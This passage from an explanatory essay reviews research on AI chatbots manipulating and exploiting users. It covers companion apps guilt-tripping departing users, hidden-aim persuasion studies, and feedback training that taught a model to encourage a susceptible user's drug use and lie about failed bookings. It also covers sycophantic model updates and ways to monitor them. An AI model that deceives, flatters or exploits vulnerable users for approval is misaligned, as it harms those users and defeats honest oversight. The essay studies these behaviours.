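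According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines treat keystroke patterns as biometric data. An app that inferred the widower's sadness from his slower typing could therefore count as emotion recognition, while an app that inferred it from the words "I miss her" would not.

The position is slightly less certain for workplaces and schools. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban there refers to AI systems that infer emotions, without using the defined term "emotion recognition system". The Commission's guidelines still limit the ban to biometric data, and CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists inferring emotions from written text as an example of what the ban excludes. But *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that those guidelines are not binding.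 A court could therefore read the ban more broadly.

Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is legal but regulated. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) classify all such systems as high-risk unless the Act bans them. The stricter duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The only AI systems the same law added to the banned list are those that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

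One duty did take effect on 2 August 2026. The operator of an emotion recognition system must tell people that they are exposed to it, at the latest when they first encounter it. The Act does not require the operator to explain why it uses the system. The European Commission gives the example of a pop-up before a computer game telling players that it records their faces to capture their emotions. Participants in the sensing experiment received a similar notice, and at least one still could not tell how the chatbot was using the signals.

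The rules on emotion recognition therefore cover a chatbot that measures the widower's pulse but not one that reads a year of his messages, which probably contain far more about what he wants and fears. A practical reason for leaving text out is that almost any chatbot has to infer something about a user's mood to reply sensibly, so a definition that included text could make ordinary chatbots high-risk. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities avoid this problem because they apply to how a system uses its knowledge of a person, whether that knowledge came from a sensor or from text.

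## Do emotional appeals work without knowledge of the individual?

Some emotional appeals work without knowledge of the individual. Sending everyone the same line can keep people talking to a chatbot after they have said goodbye. The line that worked best in experiments made people curious, which a chatbot can do without knowing anything about them. Pleading had a much smaller effect, and it is unclear whether it would work better if the chatbot knew more about the person.

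### Goodbyes on companion apps

In a preliminary study of three companion apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving rather than just closing the app. A goodbye gives the app a last chance to keep the user, because the chatbot can still reply. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) reports how popular apps used that chance when De Freitas and his colleagues tested them.

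Researchers used GPT-4o to simulate users and sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps. After four exchanges of casual conversation, the simulated user sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
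| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps together produced 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000, or 37.4%. Including Flourish, a wellness app, would lower the figure to 31.2%. Some summaries of the research give 43%, which doesn't match these counts. In Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), De Freitas says the number was much larger than anyone on the team had expected.

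The chatbots had very little information about the user, since each conversation began on a new account or in a fresh chat. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which happened in about a third of the manipulative replies. In about a fifth, the chatbot implied that leaving would hurt it, and in another fifth it pressed the user to answer a question. The most effective tactic, hinting at something the user would miss by leaving, appeared in only 16%. It would probably have been more common if the operators had carefully tuned these replies to keep people talking, but the audit can't show how the apps came to produce any of them.

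### The same line for everyone

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Each participant then chose one of three farewells to send. Jessie answered with a fixed line that depended only on the participant's randomly assigned group. After that, people could leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. They did not know they would be paid extra for staying.

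| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day (control) | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Protests at not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
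| Begs the user to stay: "I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |

All five manipulative lines beat the control on every measure. The "one more thing" line added 3.37 messages to an average of 0.23, which is where the Harvard Gazette's 14-fold increase comes from. The gain in time was about 82 seconds.

No line depended on anything the participant had said, so the first reply involved no model of the individual. GPT-4 wrote Jessie's later messages, which might have involved one. In one conversation it made further pleas, including one about being left alone again. The fixed line can explain why people answered, but some of the 3.60 messages may be due to what GPT-4 wrote next.

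The control line also slightly favors the emotional appeals in the comparison. It is a wish for a calm day, which gives the user nothing to answer, while most of the other lines are hard to leave unanswered. An unemotional line that invites a reply, such as a question about which film the user is going to watch, might also have kept people talking, but the researchers didn't test one.

Not everyone who answered wanted to stay. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message, 50 for each manipulative line. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. After "I need you!", 54% of those who answered were polite and only 2% were curious. A reply like "You take care of yourself too" counts as an extra message, but it hardly shows that the plea changed the person's mind. Since "I need you!" added only 0.7 messages on average,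 much of its effect could be second goodbyes.

### Curiosity and anger

Participants also rated how curious, angry, guilty and pleased they had felt just after Jessie's line. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to check whether a line changed a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer or wrote more.

Curiosity helped explain the success of the "one more thing" line on all three measures. The researchers read the conversations of about 49 people in that group, and all of them showed curiosity, often with a reply as short as "Sure what is it?". Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for all five lines, but not the extra time, as one would expect if people stayed just long enough to tell Jessie off. One person replied "Weirdo..." to the line about grabbing an arm. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects.

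This analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between lines, because the researchers assigned the lines at random but could not do the same with curiosity. People also rated their feelings after the conversation ended, so the rest of what Jessie wrote could have affected their memory of how they felt when they received the line.

Still, the result counts against the view that these lines work by playing on tender feelings. Curiosity is a desire to know something, so it belongs to affective modeling. But the line arouses curiosity only if the user doesn't know what the "one more thing" is, which is a fact about the user's beliefs. The writer can be certain of that fact without knowing anything else about the user, because nobody knows what a chatbot is about to say.

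Appeals to guilt may have failed because participants had so little to feel guilty about. They had known Jessie for 15 minutes and were talking to it for pay. The widower has talked to his chatbot every evening for months, so a plea that sounds absurd from a stranger might trouble him when it comes from the chatbot.

A follow-up with 1,160 people varied the length of the first conversation. The "one more thing" line worked about as well after five minutes as after 15, which is good evidence that curiosity doesn't depend on familiarity, at least over such short periods. But the line didn't use anything people had said in the extra ten minutes, so the result doesn't show whether personal knowledge would help. The follow-up also didn't test the needy line, which familiarity seems most likely to help.

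### Lines that put people off

The needy line made people want to stop using the app more than a neutral reply did, but the curious line did not. In a further experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app and read a single exchange in which the user said goodbye. Their desire to stop using the app, on a 100-point scale, averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 43 after "one more thing", 70 after "I need you!" and 74 after the line about grabbing an arm.

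*When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) reports De Freitas's view that people are not very good at detecting manipulation that works through fear of missing out. This may be slightly too strong, since readers rated all five lines, including "one more thing", as more manipulative than the neutral reply. They noticed something but apparently didn't mind it enough to want to leave the app. According to De Freitas, curiosity is less likely to keep people in the app if they perceive manipulative intent, so even "one more thing" probably depends on being fairly inconspicuous.

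If an operator sent the same line every night, it would presumably stop working, because by the fifth "one more thing" most users would have learned that what follows is never very interesting. Knowledge of the individual might help by supplying variety, since a chatbot with a year of a user's messages has many more things to bring up. Each participant in these experiments received at most one manipulative farewell from the researchers' list, so the results can't show how quickly the effect wears off.

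### Does a model need manipulative tactics?

The farewell experiments measured whether people kept chatting. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a larger set of experiments, testing Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to see whether they changed their minds or spent money.

Participants considered a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. Some talked to a model that had a hidden aim, such as promoting the risky fund, and was told not to deceive anyone or make things up. Others talked to a model that had the same kind of aim and was told to use particular manipulative tactics. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments. Afterwards, participants could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or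 giving up part of their bonus.

The researchers had a language model check the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model given manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden aim.

More than tripling the number of manipulative replies did not significantly change any of the four outcomes in the policy experiments. The table gives the share of people who switched from the opposite side to the side taken by the cards or the model.

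| Subject | Cards | Hidden aim only | Hidden aim and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

For policy and finance, the model with only a hidden aim produced nearly all of the effect. It may simply have given people a longer and more responsive argument than the cards did, which would fit the evidence that models persuade by supplying many facts.

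In health, by contrast, the manipulative instructions raised the share of people who switched supplements by 14 percentage points and strengthened the views of those who already agreed with the model. The only other significant gain was in strengthening existing views about investments, so the instructions helped in three of twelve comparisons.

The tactics may not fully explain the health result. The researchers counted them only in the policy conversations, so their frequency in the health conversations is unknown. The model with only a hidden aim was also unusually poor on health. People rated its knowledge 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.32 on policy, and the researchers suspect that its built-in caution about medical topics made it dull and repetitive. The rating rose to 3.32 with the manipulative instructions, which may have helped partly by making the model less dull to talk to.

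Results also varied by country, mostly between India and the other two. If an appeal works in one country but not in another, what looks like knowledge of people in general may be knowledge of a particular public. But the country comparisons combined results from both versions of the model and from the cards, so the differences could just reflect how readily people in each country change a survey answer.

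### Fear, guilt and blame

Akbulut and colleagues also checked which tactics were associated with persuasion. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on sources of information such as the news media.

This seems to favour belief over emotion, because sowing doubt about the news aims to change what someone believes, but the tactics can involve both. Maligning a group can make people angry as well as misinformed. The study also defines an appeal to fear as exaggerating or inventing a danger, which would usually involve a false belief.

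The correlations are weak evidence in any case. The model chose when to use each tactic, and it may have appealed to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting. These appeals would then correlate with failure even if they helped a little, just as people who take more painkillers tend to be in more pain. Akbulut's team also tested many combinations of tactic and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the significant results are probably due to chance. The team later revised the correlations after finding an error in how it filtered the data.

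The tactics were also difficult to count. The language model that checked the conversations agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. If it caught crude appeals to fear but missed subtle ones, the correlation would mostly apply to the crude ones.

A better test would assign the tactics at random, with one group hearing an appeal to fear and another hearing the same facts without it. It would also have to account for differences in what participants fear. A warning that facial recognition threatens the right to protest might alarm an activist but leave nearly everyone else indifferent. The model in these experiments had no profile of the participant, and the researchers leave highly personalised manipulation to future work.

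### Telling a model to look for vulnerabilities

In one experiment, a model instructed to study the person's feelings before choosing a tactic did no better than a model given only a hidden aim. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss decisions with GPT-4o. Some decisions were financial, such as buying a fitness tracker, and others were emotional, such as what to do after falling out with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a tracker with no reviews that was available only on pre-order.

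All three versions of the chatbot had the options and the participant's scores on a short personality test, but their instructions differed. The last two columns show how often people moved to a harmful option.

| Chatbot | Instructions | Financial | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Help the user find the most suitable option | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | Steer the user away from the best option, with the most points for one particular harmful option | 61.4% | 42.3% |
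| Manipulative with tactics | The same, with a list of tactics and orders to analyse the user's vulnerabilities and emotions | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures. The ones in the table are more likely to be right, because they add up to 100% with the other possible outcomes.)

In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, giving a chatbot a hidden aim roughly doubled harmful financial choices and tripled harmful emotional ones. Adding a list of tactics had no further detectable effect on either. The experiment may have come close to testing affective modeling itself, because in the printed prompts only the chatbot with the tactics had to consider the user's vulnerabilities and take the user's perspective. But according to the description of the methods, both manipulative chatbots reasoned this way. If the description is right, the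 experiment compared two chatbots that both modeled the user's feelings and differed only in the list of tactics.

The result is also imprecise. With about 115 decisions in each group, a rough 95% interval for the difference between the two manipulative chatbots extends about 13 percentage points either side of the estimate. Each person made three of the decisions, and accounting for that would widen the interval. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderately large benefit from the tactics, or a moderate harm.

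More fundamentally, the experiment involved hardly any real feelings that a chatbot could exploit. Participants read a prewritten request and played the person who had sent it. Someone playing a person who has quarrelled with a close friend may be content, so a chatbot that inferred hurt and loneliness from the request would have been modeling a fictional character. The researchers had good ethical reasons for using role-play, which also led them to exclude people with physical or mental illnesses. But role-play gave affective modeling little chance to help.

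The chatbot with tactics made little use of painful emotions. In emotional conversations, 46% of its replies tried to attach pleasant feelings to the harmful option, and 5% tried to induce guilt. In financial ones, it more often diverted attention from drawbacks or presented them as advantages. It therefore adapted to the kind of decision, which requires knowing only what the person is asking about.

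Sabour's team also looked for traits that made people easier to manipulate, and reported that lower self-esteem went with more harmful financial choices, which would be useful for a manipulator to know. However, the team estimated 54 such associations, 27 for each type of decision, and only two were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce two or three. Emotional stability, the trait one might most expect to matter, did not predict people's choices in either type of decision.

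### Is general knowledge of people enough?

These experiments rule out the strongest claim about personal knowledge, that emotional appeals can't work without it. A chatbot can use an emotional line to influence what people do without modeling them, as the South African lender did with its letters.

The poor results for pleading and guilt are harder to explain. These tactics may work badly on anyone. People hear guilt trips from relatives all their lives and have learned to recognise them, and Karpas describes guilt and coercion as heavy-handed tactics that put users on their guard. If that is the reason, knowing more about the person might not help much and could make things worse. The widower might find a stock plea silly but be appalled to see his wedding anniversary mentioned in a message about his subscription.

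The pleas may instead have failed because they didn't suit the users. "I need you!" depends on the user caring whether Jessie needs anyone, and most people who had met Jessie 15 minutes earlier probably did not. If so, the average hides a few people whom the plea did suit, and the spread of results is consistent with this. After the plea, the standard deviation of the number of messages was 2.20, more than twice the average of 0.93, so a small number of participants must have sent far more than the rest. They may have been lonelier or angrier, or they may simply have liked arguing with chatbots. The experiment didn't measure beforehand what participants wanted or feared.

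The evidence on curiosity better fits the view that emotional appeals can work with only general knowledge of people, but there is almost no evidence on guilt and fear. Both are partly due to how researchers chose their participants. An average over a thousand strangers will show the effect of an appeal that works on almost everyone, but mostly hide the effect of one that works only on grieving people who live alone.

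### Matching appeals to measured fears and wants

Researchers could decide between these explanations by sending the same appeals to people whose fears and wants match them and to people whose fears and wants don't. Suppose a companion app offers a paid trial that participants can cancel for a refund. Two weeks earlier, they described what they would most hate to lose in a long questionnaire that was mostly about other things. Some mainly want company in the evenings, and others want to keep a record of their conversations.

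The researchers write one message about empty evenings and another about deleted conversations, equally long and equally true. Each person who tries to cancel randomly receives the message that matches their answer, the one that doesn't, a general emotional line such as "Leaving already?", or a plain confirmation. Both personal messages go to both kinds of people, so matching can't look effective just because one message is better written.

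The figures below are invented, and show how many people would keep the trial under three different explanations.

| If... | Plain | General line | Mismatched | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge is enough | 35% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Appeals have to fit the person | 35% | 40% | 35% | 45% |
| Fitting adds little, but a bad fit backfires | 35% | 45% | 37% | 46% |

Without the general line, the last two rows would look much the same, since matched messages beat mismatched ones by ten and nine points. Readers' ratings of the GPT-4.5 charity posts described earlier followed the pattern in the last row.

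Reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points would take about 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 in total, which is fewer than Google DeepMind recruited. The researchers should record whether people keep paying, and ask them a month later whether they are glad they stayed.

Such an experiment would show whether knowing a person's fears is useful, but not whether a language model can learn them. To test that, a model could have an ordinary conversation with each person in another group and then choose which of the two messages to send them. A further group could receive messages that the model chose for other people. To compare affective modeling with belief modeling, the experiment would need another pair of messages, one that matches what a person believes and one that does not, for example about what the subscription costs or whether they can export their conversations.

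The hardest part would be finding participants with a lot at stake. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't justify causing real harm to study it, and an ethics board would be right to refuse an experiment that used recently widowed people's grief to sell them subscriptions. Researchers would have to use milder desires and smaller sums of money. If matching matters most for people in real distress, even a well-run experiment could underestimate its effect.

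## Can training teach a model to exploit vulnerable people?

Training can teach a language model to exploit vulnerable people even if nobody intends it. Researchers have shown this in simulations by rewarding a model for its users' approval. With real users, there is good evidence that such rewards change a model's behavior, but much less evidence that they make it single out vulnerable people.

### From approval to exploitation

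Developers usually finish training a model with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores have traditionally come from paid raters or from a second model trained to imitate them. Companies can also use ratings from their own users, which are free and plentiful.

Suppose the widower's companion app does this with a thumbs-up button. One Saturday he writes that he might skip his daughter's birthday lunch and stay in to chat. The model picks its words partly at random, so its replies to messages like this vary. Most encourage the user to go, but a few tell him that he has earned a quiet day. Most users prefer the encouragement. The widower, who has been dreading the lunch, gets the reply about a quiet day and gives it a thumbs-up. Training then makes that reply slightly more likely after conversations like his. The adjusted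 model collects ratings from more users, and the process repeats.

Training can target users like him because the adjustment changes how the model responds to everything in the conversation, including the app's notes about his late wife. If users with such notes keep rewarding replies that give them permission to stay at home, and other users don't, the notes themselves start to make those replies more likely, even if nobody has labeled these users as vulnerable.

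*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that paid raters are safer than users in one respect. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score it, so it can only learn what pleases raters on average. A user's rating comes with the user's own messages, which give the model information about that user.

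### When a small group changes the best policy

Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible, meaning that they reward a harmful reply, and that users rate replies out of 10 as follows.

| | Honest reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible users (2%) | 4 | 9 |
| Other users (98%) | 7 | 3 |

A model that can't tell the two groups apart has to treat everyone alike. Honest replies then earn an average of 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 4 = 6.94, while harmful ones earn 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 9 = 3.12. Harmful replies would earn more only if susceptible users made up more than four ninths of the total, or about 44%.

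A model that can tell which people are vulnerable gets the highest average rating by being honest with most people and harmful to the vulnerable 2%, which gives 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 9 = 7.04. The gain is only 0.10, so a developer watching the average rating might not notice it, but training can still move the model towards this behaviour.

Real cues are less reliable. Suppose that 90% of susceptible users and 5% of the others mention that the chatbot is their only friend. Out of 10,000 users, 180 susceptible people and 490 others would mention it. Only 27% of this group is susceptible, which is below the 44% threshold, so the honest reply still earns more on average. If just 1% of the others mention it, the group consists of 180 susceptible people and 98 others, so 65% are susceptible. The harmful reply now earns more on average from people who call the chatbot their only friend, and the 98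 who would have preferred honesty also get the harmful reply.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated Llama's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers trained Llama to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth, then repeated the process with the updated model.

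At first, all the simulated users gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful desire, such as gambling | Encourage the desire |
| Booking a trip or a table | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim that the booking had succeeded |
| Advice about a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
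| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Because all the users rewarded the model for misleading them, this didn't show that it could target particular people, so the researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Each user came with notes, supposedly from earlier chats, which described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and other users as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful desires while behaving properly with the vast majority of the others.

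In one comparison, a restaurant owner had been off methamphetamine for three days, was exhausted at work and wondered about taking a little to get through the week. When the notes about him described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take it. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, the model praised him for three days off the drug and suggested other ways to stay alert. His message and the rest of the notes were identical.

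This is strong evidence that training will teach a model to exploit a link between vulnerability and approval if there is one, but Williams and colleagues built that link into their simulation, so the result doesn't show that it exists among real users. They concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but argue that only a small minority of real users would have to rate replies this way for a model to learn to exploit them.

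### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them often helped. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, a subtler tactic that the filter frequently missed. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that were left.

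Standard tests also failed to reveal the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and when 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference. This is to be expected, because the test questions didn't include notes about a gullible user. Adding the safety training improved some scores without removing the harm, so a company that relied on those scores could have concluded that it had fixed the model.

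### Rewards from real users

Meta has trained a model on real users' approval. People can react to a message from its chatbot with a heart emoji, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, then rewarded another using those predictions along with scores for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to versions that gave predicted hearts no weight, some weight or a lot.

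The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.7%, and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. People tend to send a heart when they are leaving, so in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Some companion apps instead plead with departing users to stay, so what a model learns depends heavily on which signal the company rewards.

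The experiment by Han and colleagues shows that approval from real users can reshape a model, and that the effect on approval is greatest in emotional conversations. It can't show that the model targeted vulnerable people, because the researchers did not measure whether those people got different replies. The new model was more cheerful in general, and people looking for company may like cheerfulness more than people looking for a recipe do.

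For targeting to develop, vulnerable people also have to approve of replies that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In 1.5 million conversations, about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as bereavement combined with a financial crisis. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when Claude might have been distorting their beliefs or taking over their moral judgments and personal decisions.

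Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or sent messages it drafted, and often regretted it. Ratings therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to harm only when users notice it. This evidence is limited because users choose whether to leave a rating, each rating covers a whole conversation, and the researchers compared kinds of conversation but didn't compare vulnerable users with everyone else.

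Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use to score replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The test used 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over people's judgment. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed how often this happened. Such a reward may be safer than raw thumbs-ups, but it did not protect users either.

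### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

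Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it. The automated tests had generally looked good, the small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it, and the pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's sycophantic ChatGPT update is the best-known case of approval training going wrong with real users, but it isn't clearly a case of targeting, because OpenAI doesn't report that the model treated vulnerable people differently. In terms of the numerical example, the update would be closer to giving everyone a somewhat worse reply. OpenAI said ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory generally increases it.

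A model that treats everyone alike can still do the most damage to a few people. *The New York Times* found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update can't be responsible for all of this, because *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company's leaders began getting puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

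Agreeable replies can also harm people who aren't in crisis. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,405 people in which a single interaction with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict.

It is hard to say how much of a model's sycophancy comes from approval training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most of the evidence is observational and often can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training method. OpenAI's account has the same weakness because the company changed several things at once.

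### Training for warmth

Training can also lead a model to treat sad people worse without rewarding it for approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style, then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate them. They then asked the original and warm models factual questions, including medical ones.

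On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and when the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.2 points. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four sets of questions run from 4.9 to 8.6.) Models trained in the same way on cold, blunt replies did about as well as the originals or better, so the training process itself probably did not cause the extra errors.

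No user rated anything in this experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues had predicted the result because warm writers often avoid contradicting others, so a model that imitates their tone may learn to avoid it too. This process differs from the one Williams and colleagues studied, and "exploit" is too strong a word for it because the model gains nothing from the error. The two processes could easily combine, though, since a company that makes its model warmer because customers like it is responding to approval, even if it never trains on ratings.

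The harm from warmth training may depend on how developers build the training data. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to trick into harmful output, whereas Ibrahim's warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models did. Cheung and Yang then rewrote the training conversations so that the users were disagreeable and the model stayed warm while calming them down, which reduced the problem in their tests.

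Operators can get a model to exploit people without special training, by telling it what to sell. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales goal, and 12 of the models used a customer's distress or lack of money as a reason to buy. An operator could remove this behaviour by deleting the one sentence of instructions that caused it, but a company couldn't do the same if its model had learned to exploit people from ratings.

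### Feelings or cues?

A model that singles out lonely people may represent their loneliness, or it may only have learned which words tend to come before a good rating. Meta's model clearly learned this kind of word association for "bye".

In a follow-up experiment, Williams and colleagues made half of the users susceptible and removed the descriptions of gullibility, so that the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. Susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to exploit users described as gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had initially made it more careful. A model can therefore pick its victims without affective modeling, since liking red is neither a feeling nor a vulnerability.

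The model still has to decide what to tell users. Those who liked red wrote about cravings and temptations, and the model had to recognise what they wanted to encourage it. It presumably recognised the same desires in users who liked blue, but used them to give good advice. If so, the model already understood desires, and training taught it when to use that understanding against someone.

Even the original notes are poor evidence for the modeling of desires and emotions in particular. They described people who believe whatever the therapist says, a trait that has at least as much to do with how someone forms beliefs as with what they want or feel.

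In another follow-up, susceptible and other users had no notes and sent identical opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users. This is closer to getting to know someone, but the model could still have relied on a few telling phrases.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. In the restaurant owner's case, it wrote that he depended on its guidance and that it had to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back. This looks like deliberate use of a vulnerability, but the researchers had pressed the model to find the root of its motivation, and in most cases it justified harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues think training had distorted the model's reasoning to fit whatever earned rewards, so the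 written reasoning may not show how the model chose its replies.

### What evidence inside the model could decide?

Researchers could look for an answer in the model's activations, using something like the emotion vectors Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude. Finding a "lonely" vector active when the widower writes wouldn't be enough, because models probably represent loneliness before any approval training, and the trained model might represent it without using it.

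A better test would be to weaken that vector while leaving his messages unchanged. If the model then advised him to go to the lunch, its harmful advice had depended on its representation of his loneliness. Strengthening the vector in a conversation with a contented user should produce the harmful advice. The researchers would have to repeat both steps with an unrelated vector, since any large disturbance might change the reply.

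Researchers could also vary the conversation. A model that relies on certain words to detect loneliness should miss a lonely man who avoids them, and should mistake a cheerful man for a lonely one when he quotes a lonely character from a novel. Researchers could also give the model a new goal, such as selling the widower a place at a supper club. If the model has only learned to respond to sad messages by saying it's fine to stay at home, that won't help it make the sale, but a representation of what the widower wants would.

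Both descriptions might be right. The model's representation of loneliness could be the cue that training has linked to reward. That would count as affective modeling even if the model didn't use the representation to plan.

The widower misses the lunch whether the model relies on a representation of loneliness or on an arbitrary cue, but the difference matters to anyone trying to prevent the harm. A model that relies on a representation of loneliness could exploit lonely people when the wording changes, and perhaps in new products. That makes it more dangerous, but it also gives researchers something to monitor. A model that relies on an arbitrary cue would probably fail to exploit lonely people when the cue was missing. It would also mistreat anyone who happened to share the cue, and a monitor looking for emotions would not detect this.

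Software that reads only the conversation has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that recognised exploitative sales talk with 79% accuracy, but the detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from their training examples. A company could instead test its model on pairs of users who differ in a single detail, as Williams and colleagues did with the restaurant owner, but it would have to guess which detail to vary, and few testers would think to try the user's favourite colour.
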